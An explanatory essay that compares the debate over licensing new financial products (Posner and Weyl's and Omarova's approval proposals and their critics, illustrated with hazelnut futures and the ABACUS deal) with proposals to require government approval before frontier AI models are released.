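# Approving frontier AI models before release: lessons from the debate over licensing financial products

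## What approval before sale means

Approval before sale, or pre-market approval, means that nobody may sell or release a product until a public authority has reviewed and approved it. For example, an American company may not sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved it. The United States ran such a system for futures contracts from 1974 to 2000, and after the 2008 financial crisis several legal scholars proposed the same rule for new financial products. Governments are now debating whether to require it for the most capable AI models.

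### Two products on their way to market

Suppose the staff of a Chicago exchange learn that hazelnut growers have no way to fix a price before the harvest. They draft a contract in which a buyer and a seller agree in May to trade 10,000 pounds of hazelnuts in October at $1 a pound. Almost no one will deliver hazelnuts, because the two sides can settle the difference between $1 and the October price in cash. The contract is a derivative, meaning its value depends on something else, such as the price of a crop or a bond, or an interest rate. It is also a future, which is a derivative that fixes the price of a later sale in advance.

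Under current US rules, an exchange can open trading in a new contract a day after filing the paperwork. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures and many other derivatives, lets exchanges certify for themselves that a new contract complies with the law. The exchange submits this certification with the contract's terms and an explanation of how they meet the rules. Under the timetable in the Federal Register's *Provisions Common to Registered Entities* (2024), if the CFTC receives the filing before 8:15 on a Monday morning, trading can start at 8:15 on Tuesday.

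Under an approval rule, a firm would have to apply for permission to sell a product, not just make a filing. Posner and Weyl's *An FDA for Financial Innovation* (2012) proposes banning the sale of a new financial product until a government agency decides that people would probably use it more to protect themselves against risk than to gamble.

When a company finishes training a frontier model, a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time, its own engineers are probably already using it, which is called internal use. Deployment begins when the company makes the model available to outside users. Without an approval rule, the company runs whatever tests it thinks worthwhile, watches its competitors' launch dates, and deploys when it chooses. An approval rule would require it to give a public authority its test results, and perhaps access to the model, and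 to wait for approval before deploying. If the authority refused, the company could retrain the model or add safeguards and apply again. Whether its engineers could keep using the model in the meantime would depend on how legislators had drafted the rule.

### A farmer and a trader

A hazelnut grower expects to harvest 10,000 pounds in October. At $1 a pound the crop will bring her $10,000, but the price could just as well be 80 cents or $1.20. So she sells one of the new contracts. If the price falls to 80 cents, the crop brings $8,000 and the contract pays her $2,000. If it rises to $1.20, the crop brings $12,000 and she owes $2,000 on the contract. She ends up with $10,000 either way. Using a financial product to reduce a risk one already bears is called hedging.

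The trader who bought the contract owns no hazelnuts and wants none. He believes the price will rise, and he makes or loses $2,000 depending on whether he is right. He is speculating, which means buying a financial product to profit from a belief about the future, and this adds to his risk. The speculator is useful in this trade because somebody has to take on the risk that the grower wants to shed. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Derivatives and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission* (2025) adds that speculators make it easier for everyone to enter and exit trades.

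But nothing in the contract limits who may sign it, so two traders who disagree about the October price can sign it with each other. Each then takes on a new risk, and one can gain only what the other loses. Posner and Weyl want to suppress trades like this, but the grower uses the same contract as the two traders. An agency that reviews it before the first trade therefore has to forecast who the customers will be, a difficulty that recurs throughout the debate.

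Speculation can also hurt people who had no part in it. If the trader buys from a thousand growers instead of one, mostly with borrowed money, and the price drops to 80 cents, he owes them $2 million that he does not have. The growers lose the protection they thought they had, some of them cannot repay the local bank, and the bank gets into trouble too. Systemic risk is the risk that one failure spreads in this way and disables a whole system, such as a country's banks. Futures exchanges guard against it by collecting money from the losing side every day, so that debts cannot build up unnoticed. Before 2010, no US law required that safeguard for most of the derivatives that firms traded privately.

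Economists still disagree about how much derivatives were to blame for the 2008 crisis. According to the Congressional Research Service, complex derivatives let investors place many bets on the same American home loans, so losses multiplied and spread when the housing boom ended. Firms did not have to report most of these contracts, so nobody could tell who owed what to whom, and banks grew afraid to lend.

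### From disclosure to a ban

Approval is near the strict end of a range of rules. Disclosure is at the light end. It requires the seller to publish certain facts or report them to a regulator, but allows the sale whatever those facts are. The Dodd-Frank Act, the main US financial reform after the crisis, requires firms to report every swap (a private agreement to exchange one stream of payments for another) to a database that regulators can consult. AI developers had a comparable duty under President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required them to report certain test results to the government until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 (Linklaters, *New U.S. AI Executive Order favors tech innovation while prioritizing security*).

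Registration goes further, because the seller must join an official list and accept the duties that come with it. Firms that deal heavily in swaps must register with a US regulator and then hold a minimum amount of capital and follow rules of business conduct.

Under self-certification, the seller declares that its product meets the rules and may then sell it, while the regulator keeps the power to object. The hazelnut contract would reach the market this way. The power to object can be narrow. *Listing products for trading by certification*, a rule in the eCFR (the government's online text of federal regulations), allows the CFTC to suspend a listing only while it pursues a case over a false certification or a petition to change the contract's terms. The commissioners must decide on the suspension themselves instead of leaving it to staff.

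A government can also test a product before its release without having the power to block it. President Trump's executive order of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), invites developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before they share them with other partners. Developers may decline, and the order disclaims any mandatory licensing. Several had already submitted models for security tests to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests frontier models, as the law firm Taft notes in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Such tests can still be useful, because a company that learns of a dangerous flaw may well hold the model back, even though it doesn't have to.

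Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, define approval as a regime in which a regulator makes a firm test its product and then uses the results to decide whether the firm may go ahead. They insist on both elements. Many rules require tests and others keep firms out of a market, but a firm's incentives change when permission depends on test results. The firm tests more than it otherwise would, because the regulator probably sets a higher bar for release than the firm would set for itself. It also has a reason to behave well towards the regulator, because it will need approval for its next product. They point out that most of the expense comes from the experiments, not the regulator's decision.

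Approval before sale means that a developer needs permission to release a model, so a government veto alone falls short of it. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) reports that in September 2026 US senators were negotiating a bill that would let the government block the release of certain models. If officials have to act to stop a release, a model that a busy or understaffed agency never examines will be released, whereas a permission requirement would prevent its release.

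The strictest option is a ban, which no evidence from the seller can lift. Posner and Weyl think a ban would have been reasonable for "naked" credit default swaps. A credit default swap pays out if a borrower fails to repay a bond. It is naked if the holder does not own the bond, so buying one is like insuring a neighbour's house against fire. For AI, *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (Lorica, 2026) mentions proposals to prohibit the development of "superintelligence". Such a ban would apply earlier than any rule about sale, because it would cover work inside the developer.

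### Licensing the firm or approving the product

People often use "licensing" for two different decisions: whether a firm is fit to be in the business, and whether a particular product may go on sale, whoever makes it. The second is product approval. American futures regulation now relies more on licensing firms. An exchange needs the CFTC's designation before it can operate, but the CFTC then largely trusts it to certify its own contracts.

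A regulator can also combine firm licensing with product approval. In *From Reaction to Prevention* (2013), the law professor Omarova proposed a review of each complex financial product that would include an "institutional capacity" test. The applicant would have to show that it had the capital, staff, internal controls and regulatory record to handle that product's risks, so a well-run bank might win approval for a contract that a reckless one could not. In AI, a firm license might depend on how well a developer guards its models against theft, and product approval on what a given model can do. Carpenter and Ezell list proposals to require licenses at several points, including training a model, deploying it and running large data centers.

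### The four parts of an approval system

Whoever drafts an approval law has to decide what it covers, who bears the burden of proof, what evidence counts, and what happens if the regulator misses its deadline. Depending on these choices, the law can be close to a ban or close to self-certification.

Omarova considers coverage, or which products need approval, perhaps the most critical and most difficult design problem. The definition must be wide enough to catch dangerous products without discouraging useful ones. It must also settle when a changed product counts as a new one. As a first attempt, she lists features such as the payment terms, the intended users and the underlying assets, and would require a new application for a significant change in any of them. The executive order of June 2026 instead defines coverage for AI by capability. The director of the National Security Agency decides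 which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified benchmark of their cyberattack and defense capabilities.

Omarova's plan places the burden of proof on the applicant, unlike the voluntary approval procedure that the CFTC still offers to exchanges. Her applicant would have to prove that the product serves a productive purpose that existing products do not, that this purpose significantly outweighs its use for speculation, and that it poses no unacceptable systemic risk. The regulator would reject the product if it remained in doubt. Under the eCFR's *Voluntary submission of new products for Commission review and approval*, the CFTC must approve a contract unless its terms break the law, even if it is unsure whether they do.

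Applicants submit different evidence in each field. A drug company submits clinical trials. An applicant under Omarova's proposal would submit an account of its own finances and the product's target market, and would have to keep reporting afterwards on who was actually using the product. An AI developer would submit the results of tests such as red teaming, in which people try to make the model cause harm.

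The effect of a missed deadline helps determine how much power an agency has. The CFTC has 45 days to review a contract under its voluntary procedure, and may take up to 45 more if the contract raises novel or complex issues or the application is incomplete. If it has not refused the contract by then, the law treats the contract as approved. A legislature could instead treat a missed deadline as a refusal, which would let an agency block a product without giving a reason.

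### Two ways to be wrong

A reviewer can approve a product that proves harmful (a false approval) or block one that would have been beneficial (a false rejection). If the agency wrongly rejects the hazelnut contract, the growers still bear the risk of a bad October, and most of them never hear that the contract was proposed. With AI models, both errors can concern the same ability. A model that finds security holes in a hospital's software can help a thief break in, but it can also help the hospital fix the holes if the hospital gets the model first.

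For any given quality of evidence, a stricter reviewer makes fewer false approvals and more false rejections. Only better evidence reduces both errors. When evidence is limited, as it usually is for a product nobody has used yet, the burden of proof and the deadline determine which error the system will make.

### Why compare AI with finance as well as drugs

Most people who want approval for AI models point to the FDA, and so do Posner and Weyl for finance. Drugs suit the method unusually well. A drug is one identifiable molecule. Its maker tests it on animals, then on people in a series of trials, and a regulator can follow the trials as they happen. As Carpenter and Ezell explain, the possible harms are mostly familiar ones, such as liver damage, and doctors have measured them for decades. A trial of a few thousand patients can stand in for millions because what a pill does to one patient's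 liver does not depend on who else is taking it. (Antibiotics are a partial exception, since their overuse breeds resistant bacteria.)

New financial products and AI models lack most of these advantages in similar ways. A rival can copy a contract by copying its text, and anyone who obtains a model's trained parameters can run a copy, although training the original is expensive. Both are also quick to change. A bank's lawyers can redraft a payment clause in an afternoon, and an engineer can alter a model's behavior with a short round of extra training.

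Above all, the harm depends on what other people do. The hazelnut contract is harmless among a hundred growers but could be dangerous once banks have borrowed heavily to bet on it. No regulator can run a trial of that, because there is no second financial system to serve as a control group. Testers can measure a good deal about an AI model before its release, but they cannot observe what millions of users, some of them hostile, will later do with it or connect it to. Carpenter and Ezell conclude that simply applying the FDA's method to frontier models would be a poor fit, though they leave open the possibility that better tests and a more visible industry could one day give AI regulators the conditions that drug regulators already have.

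## The case for approving financial products before sale

The debate about approving financial products began in 2008 with mortgages and credit cards. That year the law professors Elizabeth Warren and Oren Bar-Gill called for a commission to set safety standards for consumer credit, as an American agency already did for household goods. The economist Joseph Stiglitz wanted such a commission to make sure that each product helped people manage risk. Daniel Carpenter, who later wrote *An FDA for AI?* with Ezell, wanted it to have the power to veto products based on evidence from trials, such as a limited sale. As Omarova recounts in *License to Deal* (2012), Congress created a consumer finance bureau in 2010 but gave it no explicit power to review products before sale. Posner and Weyl point to the economists Gerald Epstein and James Crotty, who in 2009 proposed a precautionary principle for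 financial products, under which regulators would act against a serious danger before anyone had proved that it was real.

Posner and Weyl made a fuller proposal in 2012, as did Omarova, whose draft they learned of only after circulating their own. Both proposals are aimed mainly at derivatives and would let an agency refuse a new product. Both cite as a precedent the system the United States used for futures contracts until 2000. They differ on what makes a product harmful. Posner and Weyl object to betting because it hurts the people who bet, while Omarova objects to complexity because it can bring down banks and leave everyone else to pay for the losses.

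### Why a bet leaves two people worse off

The more money a person has, the less an extra dollar matters to her. Going from nothing to $10,000 changes her life more than going from $10,000 to $20,000. So most people would rather have $10,000 for certain than toss a coin for $20,000 or nothing, although the two are worth the same on average. Economists call this preference risk aversion, and Posner and Weyl base their argument on it.

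Suppose the two traders who bet $2,000 on the October price of hazelnuts each start with $10,000, and each trader's satisfaction grows with the square root of his wealth, a simple way to model risk aversion. Before the bet, each has √10,000 = 100 units of satisfaction, for a total of 200. Afterwards, the winner has √12,000, about 109.5, and the loser has √8,000, about 89.4. The total drops by about 1, to 199, whoever wins. The drop grows faster than the stake. If they bet $8,000 instead, four times as much, the total drops by about 21, to 179.

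The same contract has the opposite effect for the hazelnut grower. She pays money in a good October, when she has plenty, and receives it in a bad one.

Posner and Weyl argue that the traders' willingness to sign does not show that both gain, although economists usually treat a voluntary trade as evidence of that. In their example, a seller thinks a share is worth $100, a buyer thinks it is worth $110, and they trade at $105. Each expects a profit, but only one can turn out to be right, whereas the buyer and seller of a television can both stay happy with the deal. Posner and Weyl conclude that a rational person bets only if he enjoys gambling, at least one party is confused, or the trade is a way around some regulation. Someone who enjoys gambling can have more fun at less risk in a casino, and they think the other two reasons are extremely common.

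Posner and Weyl judge the bet from an outside observer's view rather than by each trader's own forecast. That choice can change the conclusion. In *Speculation and Risk Sharing with New Financial Assets*, Simsek (2012) models traders who disagree, and the market counts as efficient if one measures each trader's welfare by that trader's own beliefs. Several economists reject this measure because the traders' conflicting beliefs cannot all be right, but Simsek takes no strong position. A reader who thinks adults should be free to act on their own forecasts and live with the result can reject Posner and Weyl's case here, unless the bets also hurt other people.

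Posner and Weyl accept that some speculation is useful. Investors who bet on a promising company's future by buying its shares help it raise money. The benefit depends on whether someone outside the market can use the information in the price. Their example of useless speed is a $300 million cable between Chicago and New York that saved traders three milliseconds. A farmer choosing between corn and wheat gains nothing from learning the price that much sooner.

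### Posner and Weyl's test

Posner and Weyl argue that financial products, like medicines, should need approval before sale, even though most goods do not. A person buying a television knows her own tastes better than any official could, but the best way to invest her savings depends on a few plain facts, such as her age and job, and on some difficult mathematics. She learns slowly from her mistakes, because a bad investment can do well for years until a crisis comes. Bad investments can also harm a whole society, as they did in 2008.

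The proposed agency would start with a market study like the one a firm does before launching a product. A derivative pays out when some event occurs, so officials would first estimate how many people lose money when that event happens. They would then work out how else those people could protect themselves, and how much those people would pay for the derivative given that alternative. The total they would all pay is the derivative's value for hedging.

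Speculative demand is harder to estimate, and Posner and Weyl divide it into four kinds. One comes from buyers who disagree about the future. To predict how many of these buyers there will be, officials would ask professional forecasters to value the product and see how widely their answers vary. They could also look at how much betting similar products have attracted.

Other buyers want to avoid a regulation. Banks have to fund part of their risk-taking with their own capital, and a new derivative may let a bank take the same risk with less capital. Since banks disclose much about their holdings, officials could calculate how much capital the product would save them and, from that, how much of the product they would buy. Officials can estimate demand in much the same way for investors who want to pay a lower tax rate without changing what they do in the real economy.

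The remaining kind of demand is for products that exploit buyers' rules of thumb. Many pension funds and towns will buy any bond with a top credit rating. Before 2008, banks built bonds that earned this rating even though a general slump could make them worthless. Officials would look for new products with a high rating and unusual risks, and estimate demand for them from sales of earlier ones.

Officials would then weigh hedging against betting. The crude way is to count contracts and refuse a product if people would use it more often for betting than for hedging. Posner and Weyl prefer to compare what hedgers gain with what speculators lose, though this is harder. The choice matters because a few enormous bets can do more harm than thousands of small hedges do good. If the answer is still unclear, officials would consider whether the product helps businesses raise money, whether it merely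 speeds up trading, and whether outsiders could learn anything useful from its price.

Posner and Weyl expect all this to be much cheaper and quicker than a drug trial, because most of the data already exist. They think the closest model is merger review, in which officials weigh harm to competition against gains in efficiency. They would ask a firm only for a forecast of short- to medium-term demand, which they say it needs anyway to project its profits. That is a little optimistic, because a firm needs to know how many customers it will have but has less reason to find out which of them are betting.

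### Betting on national income

The economist Robert Shiller proposed contracts tied to economic growth in the G7, a group of seven large rich countries. A contract might pay out when some of these economies grow and lose value when others do. People's wages and jobs depend on their national economy, so these contracts could insure them against a bad decade at home. Stefano Athanasoulis and Shiller estimated the benefit at roughly $400 per American, using more than forty years of data and assuming that everyone in a country was identical.

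Simsek used the same data and settings but let people disagree about future growth, so that a contract on growth was also a way to bet on it. Posner and Weyl report that if people disagreed as much as the professional forecasters in a survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, the betting would cost them thousands of dollars each. Even if the public disagreed only a tenth as much, the harm from betting would outweigh the benefit of the insurance.

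The gap is so wide because incomes in rich countries are fairly steady and tend to rise and fall together, which leaves little risk for the insurance to remove. But a person who trusts her own forecast may stake a larger share of her income than the insurance could have protected. Simsek told MIT News that betting is "inherently a risk-increasing activity." In his model, when disagreement is large enough, a profit-seeking firm designs the products that increase risk the most.

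Another of Simsek's results implies that the agency's job is harder than Posner and Weyl suggest. Suppose two people disagree about the Swiss franc but agree about the euro, which tends to move with it. If they can trade only the franc, their bets also expose them to anything that affects Europe as a whole, so they bet cautiously. Once they can trade the euro too, they can cancel out that shared risk and bet more on the part they disagree about. Simsek proves that in his model a new product always increases speculative risk, even if everyone agrees on what it is worth. Posner and Weyl, by contrast, write that if forecasters agree on a product's value, nobody can use it to speculate. If Simsek is right, a survey about the new product alone would miss some of the danger, and officials would have to study how people might combine it with products already on sale.

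Based on the arithmetic, regulators should seemingly refuse the national income contracts, yet Posner and Weyl call this a "close run case". The contracts might let governments raise money in a way closer to selling shares than to borrowing, and their prices might help businesses and officials plan. Posner and Weyl put no dollar figure on either benefit. They also admit that their calculation of harm is primitive, and they want a real agency to use data on individuals. Still, if unmeasured benefits can balance losses of thousands of dollars per person, the test leaves officials much more discretion than its formulas suggest.

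### Approval with conditions

A simple yes-or-no decision works badly for a product like the hazelnut contract, which helps some buyers and harms others. Posner and Weyl borrow a solution from insurance law. In eighteenth-century England, people bought life insurance on politicians and other celebrities and collected if they died. The insurable interest rule, a response to this practice, makes a policy valid only if the insured event would cause the buyer a real loss, so a wife can insure her husband's life but a stranger cannot.

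One traditional defense of requiring insurance buyers to have a stake in what they insure is that it removes a motive for murder. Posner and Weyl find this weak, because insurers lose money on such murders and can turn away suspicious customers. They defend the rule as a way to stop gambling, and the agency they propose could make it a condition of approving a derivative. A firm could then sell a credit default swap only to someone who owned the bond, and courts would not enforce a swap sold to anyone else.

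Judging contracts after they are sold works best when a court can easily check whether the buyer had something to lose. American courts used to refuse to enforce gambling contracts, which they tried to identify by asking whether the parties "intended" to gamble. Posner and Weyl think the courts were bound to fail, because a hedge and a bet can have identical terms. To tell them apart, a judge has to know what else the parties own.

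The rule also fits insurance better than futures. The trader who buys from the hazelnut grower has no crop to protect, so if the rule applied to both sides, the grower might find nobody to trade with. Posner and Weyl expect the agency they propose would approve commodity futures despite the speculation, because many people use the prices to decide what to plant, store and sell.

If officials cannot tell how much betting a product will attract, Posner and Weyl would let them approve it provisionally. They imagine an agency that has never seen life insurance. It could count the breadwinners with families and estimate how much cheaper insurance would be for them than saving, but it would struggle to predict how many people would gamble on strangers' deaths. So it would let sales begin, later use its legal powers to demand the insurers' records, and ban the product if the gambling did more harm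 than the insurance did good. The agency could then base its decision on how customers had used the product instead of a forecast, though any harm during the trial period would already have happened.

The approval requirement would not apply to products already on the market. Posner and Weyl would exempt even naked credit default swaps. They would also exempt ordinary share options and interest rate swaps, which their agency would probably have refused when they were new. They argue that people learn how to value a product over time and so disagree about it less, and that regulators gradually close the loopholes it opened.

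### Omarova's argument from complexity

Omarova is concerned mainly with the dealer, usually a large bank, that designs and sells the product, and less with the customer who makes a bad bet. A dealer earns most from a complex product while nobody else offers it. Rivals can soon copy it, the price falls, and the dealer needs a new product. She calls this strategic complexity, a steady supply of new and complicated products whether or not anyone needs them. Her 2013 article suggests that the approval process should aim mainly to limit strategic complexity, ahead of speculation and borrowing, so that officials have a clear goal.

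Complexity makes financial products dangerous in several ways. The products are hard to value, so firms rely on mathematical models whose assumptions may fail in a crisis. Dealers offset their own risks by trading with other dealers, which links them through contracts that none of them can see in full. When trouble starts, investors who never quite understood what they owned rush to sell. Each firm has little reason to worry about this in advance, since much of the cost of a collapse falls on others.

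Omarova's premise is that if officials cannot control the risks of complexity, they should let less of it into the financial system, and that the best time to stop it is before the first sale. She doesn't think complex products are always harmful. She puts the burden of proof on the seller because the seller knows the most about the product and has the strongest reason to withhold that information.

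To pass Omarova's economic purpose test, a firm would have to name the product's intended users and the business need it serves. "Long-term investors searching for yield" would be too vague, and higher fees or trading profits would not count as a purpose. She also suggests a presumption against products that only banks, insurers and investment funds would use. A firm could overcome it by showing a link to something outside finance, such as lending to businesses.

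Omarova illustrates the test with a total return swap, in which a bank pays a hedge fund whatever a basket of shares earns, in exchange for regular payments. The bank would have to explain why the fund does not simply borrow money and buy the shares. She thinks the only real answer is likely to be that the swap gets around a regulation and lets the fund make a bigger bet with borrowed money, so the product would fail the test.

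Under the institutional capacity test, officials would assess the seller's capital, controls and record. They would also consider whether the product gave the firm a conflict of interest, and whether the new business would make it so large or so entangled with other firms that the government could not let it fail. They could also require the firm to hold extra capital against that product.

The systemic effects test is deliberately broad. The firm would have to show that its product did not make the financial system unacceptably fragile, and officials could also weigh other public policy concerns. Omarova gives the example of the Pentagon's 2003 plan for "terrorism futures", which the authorities rejected on such grounds. The plan would have created a market in contracts that paid out if certain political events occurred in the Middle East.

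### The ABACUS deal

Omarova applies her tests to one of the best-known deals of the crisis, Goldman Sachs's ABACUS 2007-AC1. The deal was a synthetic collateralized debt obligation, or CDO. An ordinary CDO pools the income from many loans or bonds and sells claims on it. A synthetic CDO contains credit default swaps instead of loans, so one side gains if the borrowers pay and the other gains if they default. Goldman based ABACUS on home loans to risky borrowers and designed it so that its client Paulson & Co., one of the world's largest hedge funds, could bet against those loans. The fund made large profits when the housing market collapsed. In 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission sued Goldman for misleading the other investors about the fund's part in choosing the loans, and Goldman settled for $550 million.

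Omarova thinks investor protection law did not fully capture what was wrong with the deal. Under her scheme, Goldman would have had to disclose the details in advance, and she expects it would have had great difficulty passing both the economic purpose test and the systemic effects test. She also considers a hypothetical in which Goldman designed the CDO for builders who wanted protection against a fall in house prices. That would meet a genuine business need, but she would still let the regulator block the deal because it might destabilize the housing market.

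The first version is easier to judge, because an official in 2007 could have seen that a hedge fund wanted to place a bet. But refusing the builders would have required the official to foresee the danger to the housing market, and Omarova herself mentions evidence that regulators were complacent before the crisis.

The example of the builders also shows how the two proposals differ. A builder who collects a payout when house prices fall is hedging, and Posner and Weyl would count that in the product's favor. They mostly leave systemic risk aside as a separate and more complicated problem, though they expect that reducing speculation would also reduce that risk. Omarova would let the danger to outsiders override the benefit to the builders. The two proposed agencies would often refuse the same products, because her economic purpose test also screens out speculation, but they would look for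 different evidence.

Omarova also argues that Posner and Weyl's method is too simple in dividing demand into hedging and speculation. A trader may buy one product to hedge a bet made with another, and a long chain of such hedges can add up to a huge gamble. The 2013 version of Posner and Weyl's article uses the terms "insurance" and "gambling" instead, but insuring a gamble raises the same difficulty. Omarova would have officials examine the facts of each case, as judges do. Her approach handles unusual cases better, but it gives a rejected firm fewer grounds to challenge the decision. A firm can dispute an estimate of how many customers are hedging, but there is no agreed measure of "unacceptable" systemic risk.

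### The commission and its critics

Omarova would give the job to a new Financial Product Approval Commission with well-paid staff and money for outside experts. It would have 90 days to decide on an application and could extend the deadline three times, by 90 days each, so a difficult case might take almost a year. A public council of academics and consumer representatives, modeled on the FDA's expert committees, would take part in each review. A contract sold without approval would be void, and a customer who bought it in good faith could sue. Each approved product would carry an identifying number so investigators could trace it to the firm that created it.

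The commission could also let a firm try out a product on a small scale while collecting data, but Omarova is wary of this. She warns that even a single transaction might do irreversible damage to the financial system, and many of the riskiest products are made to order for one client, so they can't be tested on a small scale first.

She expects critics to say that approval would stifle innovation. She answers that they assume innovation is good, when the crisis showed that it can be very costly, especially for the poor. She would still allow new products, but only if they promised a real economic benefit and met other conditions. She finds it harder to answer the objection that business would move abroad. Large banks can relocate their trading easily, and she accepts that the scheme might succeed only if other financial centers adopted something similar. She concedes to critics that approval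 is partly paternalistic, but says that it mainly makes firms explain themselves and bans nothing outright.

Omarova openly acknowledges unsolved practical problems, including how to define a complex product, which she leaves largely to legislators. The scheme would be expensive, but she argues that the expense would be trivial next to that of another crisis. This comparison is incomplete because she doesn't estimate how much the scheme would reduce the chance of a crisis. In *Benefit-Cost Analysis for Financial Regulation*, Posner and Weyl call for this kind of calculation, which would weigh the risk of a crisis against the growth a country gives up in good times. Omarova also admits that regulators had lost credibility by 2012, but she replies that bad regulators can spoil any system and that even mediocre ones would cope better if firms had to justify the complexity they create.

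Finally, Omarova considers a milder scheme, in which firms would have to explain new products to officials who could comment but not refuse. It would produce useful information, and some firms might drop a product to avoid awkward questions. But she doubts that firms would be frank with officials who could not stop them, and she expects that everyone would ignore the comments while prices were rising. She thinks only a real threat of refusal would change how the financial industry behaves. Her doubts apply at least as strongly to voluntary government tests of AI models, since AI developers can decline to take part.

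## The case against approving financial products before sale

Posner and Weyl's proposal won praise from a *New York Times* columnist in the spring of 2012, and economists and lawyers soon attacked it. Several of these critics accepted that finance needs rules. Some of their objections apply only to an agency that judges whether a product is useful to society, not to one that asks only whether the product could bring down a bank. Others apply to any agency that has to decide before the first sale.

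### Is speculation a waste?

Suppose a trader learns in June that frost has damaged the hazelnut crop. He buys October contracts, others notice, and the price rises from $1 to $1.30. He trades for the money, but the higher price also lets a chocolate maker change her recipes early and a warehouse hold back last year's nuts. Economists call this price discovery. One of them, David Henderson, writes at Econlib that it is a public good and a strong reason to allow speculation.

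Henderson also rejects the idea that a bet is worthless because one side must lose. He points out that one side must lose in tennis too, and people play because they enjoy it. He says some of his professors at UCLA bet on shares for fun, which was cheaper than flying to Las Vegas to gamble. He endorses the economist Robin Hanson's argument that Posner and Weyl's reasoning would justify banning conversations about elections.

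Posner and Weyl could easily answer Hanson, though they don't do so in their paper. They object to bets because bets make both sides' incomes less certain, but no money changes hands in an argument about an election. The tennis comparison is stronger, because they accept entertainment as a reason to allow casinos. But they say that people in financial markets usually want security, not fun, and rarely understand the risks. Henderson points out that they give no evidence for this.

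They dealt with price discovery in the original paper, and they agree with Henderson about the frost. They quote Adam Smith's defense of the corn merchant, who raises prices early in a bad year so that the grain lasts. They object only to trading that is faster than outsiders can use. Power stations adjust their output constantly, so electricity futures may need to trade within seconds. But companies issue shares so rarely that, in their view, the economy would lose little if most shares traded once a day or even once a week.

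The two sides disagree more sharply about credit default swaps. Truth on the Market, a law and economics blog, argues that investors can learn a great deal about a borrower's finances from the price of a swap. Posner and Weyl reply that investors could already learn this by comparing the borrower's bonds with safe government bonds. They cite work by Stefano Giglio, who found that market prices predicted defaults no better after the boom in swaps. *Against Casino Finance* (Posner and Weyl 2013) adds research by Bai, Philippon and Savov, who found that markets predict future asset prices no better than they used to, despite deregulation and faster computers. So the extra trading of recent decades seems to have made prices little more accurate. But prices might still get worse if an agency drove out speculators such as the trader who heard about the frost.

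The finance professor Darrell Duffie thinks restrictions on speculation would discourage investors who bet against the crowd and reinforce herd behavior, according to Stanford GSB (2015). The ABACUS deal partly supports him. Paulson's hedge fund was right about risky home loans when most of the market was wrong, and Omarova would have had the regulator refuse its bet. But if Goldman hid the fund's role from the other investors, as the authorities alleged, the fund's skepticism could do little to warn them.

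These arguments count only against a test of social usefulness. An agency concerned purely with the safety of the financial system could let people bet as long as the losses stayed with the bettors.

### Telling a bet from a hedge

In a May 2012 blog post, the economist John Cochrane argues that drug regulators have a clear definition of success and an objective way to test for it, and that a financial agency would have neither. He writes that people have traded shares and options for 400 years without agreeing on which trades are speculative.

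Cochrane illustrates this with an option on shares in the East India Company. Your spies see a ship coming up the Thames, low in the water and apparently loaded with spices. You have only £5, so you spend it on the right to buy a share for £100. If the share rises to £120, your option is worth perhaps £22. If the ship was low because it was leaking, you lose only the £5. He says traders invented options for this kind of bet and discovered much later that they were also useful for hedging.

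Duffie (2014) proves in *Challenges to a Policy Treatment of Speculative Trading* that, in a standard model, a trader with unusual beliefs acts exactly like one who shares everybody else's beliefs but has a risk to get rid of. Suppose the October contract trades at $1 and a pessimist expects a price of 90 cents. Given how much she dislikes risk, she sells contracts for 10,000 pounds. A grower who agrees with the market's forecast but has 10,000 pounds of hazelnuts sells the same amount. An official who saw only their trades could not tell the pessimist from the grower.

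The official must also know what else each trader owns, as Posner and Weyl had accepted. It is easy to check whether someone owns an orchard, but harder to check what traders own on an exchange, where computers split orders among anonymous traders. It is hardest for market makers, the dealers who buy immediately from clients in a hurry to sell. Market makers are speculators because they take on risk in the hope of a profit, but Duffie thinks markets work much better with them.

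Posner and Weyl could answer that their agency would only need to estimate how much betting a product would attract, not classify every trade. Cochrane says nobody has credibly made such an estimate even for an existing security, and he challenges them to produce a single evaluation that survives scrutiny. The closest they have is Simsek's rough calculation for contracts on national income. Cochrane also doubts their plan to survey forecasters. He suggests giving 100 analysts all of a company's data except its share price, and seeing how many can estimate that price to within a factor of ten. If few can, the survey would make almost any new company's shares look like a vehicle for gambling.

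Posner and Weyl want the agency to stop products that exploit loopholes in bank rules and tax law. Cochrane answers with another argument, which he calls an airtight proof. If bank supervisors and tax officials often take ten years to notice a loophole, he argues, a panel of experts could hardly spot it in advance. And if the panel could, the supervisors could close the loophole themselves.

The proof has a gap, because supervisors and the officials who approve products would have different information. A supervisor has to find the trick among thousands of transactions, but a seller seeking approval would have to explain the product to the agency before anyone could buy it. Omarova builds her scheme on this difference, though she was not answering Cochrane. Cochrane's example of junk bonds, the bonds of companies with poor credit, is harder to dismiss. Posner and Weyl praise these bonds for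 helping small firms raise money. Cochrane points out that in the 1980s American savings and loan associations, which the rules restricted to bonds, used junk bonds to take the kind of risk that comes with shares. Posner and Weyl do not mention this, though they wrote decades later.

### Apple's shares and the fear of blame

The writer at Truth on the Market, who admits not having read the paper yet, doubts that even selfless officials could know whether a product's benefits justify its risks. When Apple first sold shares to the public in 1980, Massachusetts securities regulators barred the sale in their state because they thought the price was too high.

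Posner and Weyl do not discuss the Apple case, but their paper suggests a reply. Their agency would ask what people would use a product for, not whether its price was fair, and they count it strongly in a product's favor if it helps a company raise money. The case is also a single example, which critics remember because Apple did so well, while the worthless shares that state regulators kept out are mostly forgotten. But Apple could still sell its shares in other states, whereas a refusal by a national agency would have stopped the sale across the country.

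The blog's second objection applies to any approval system, whatever test it uses. An official who approves a product that ruins investors can expect hostile press coverage and a hearing in Congress, but hardly anyone notices if she refuses a good one. This gives her a reason to refuse too often, and critics have long made the same argument about the FDA.

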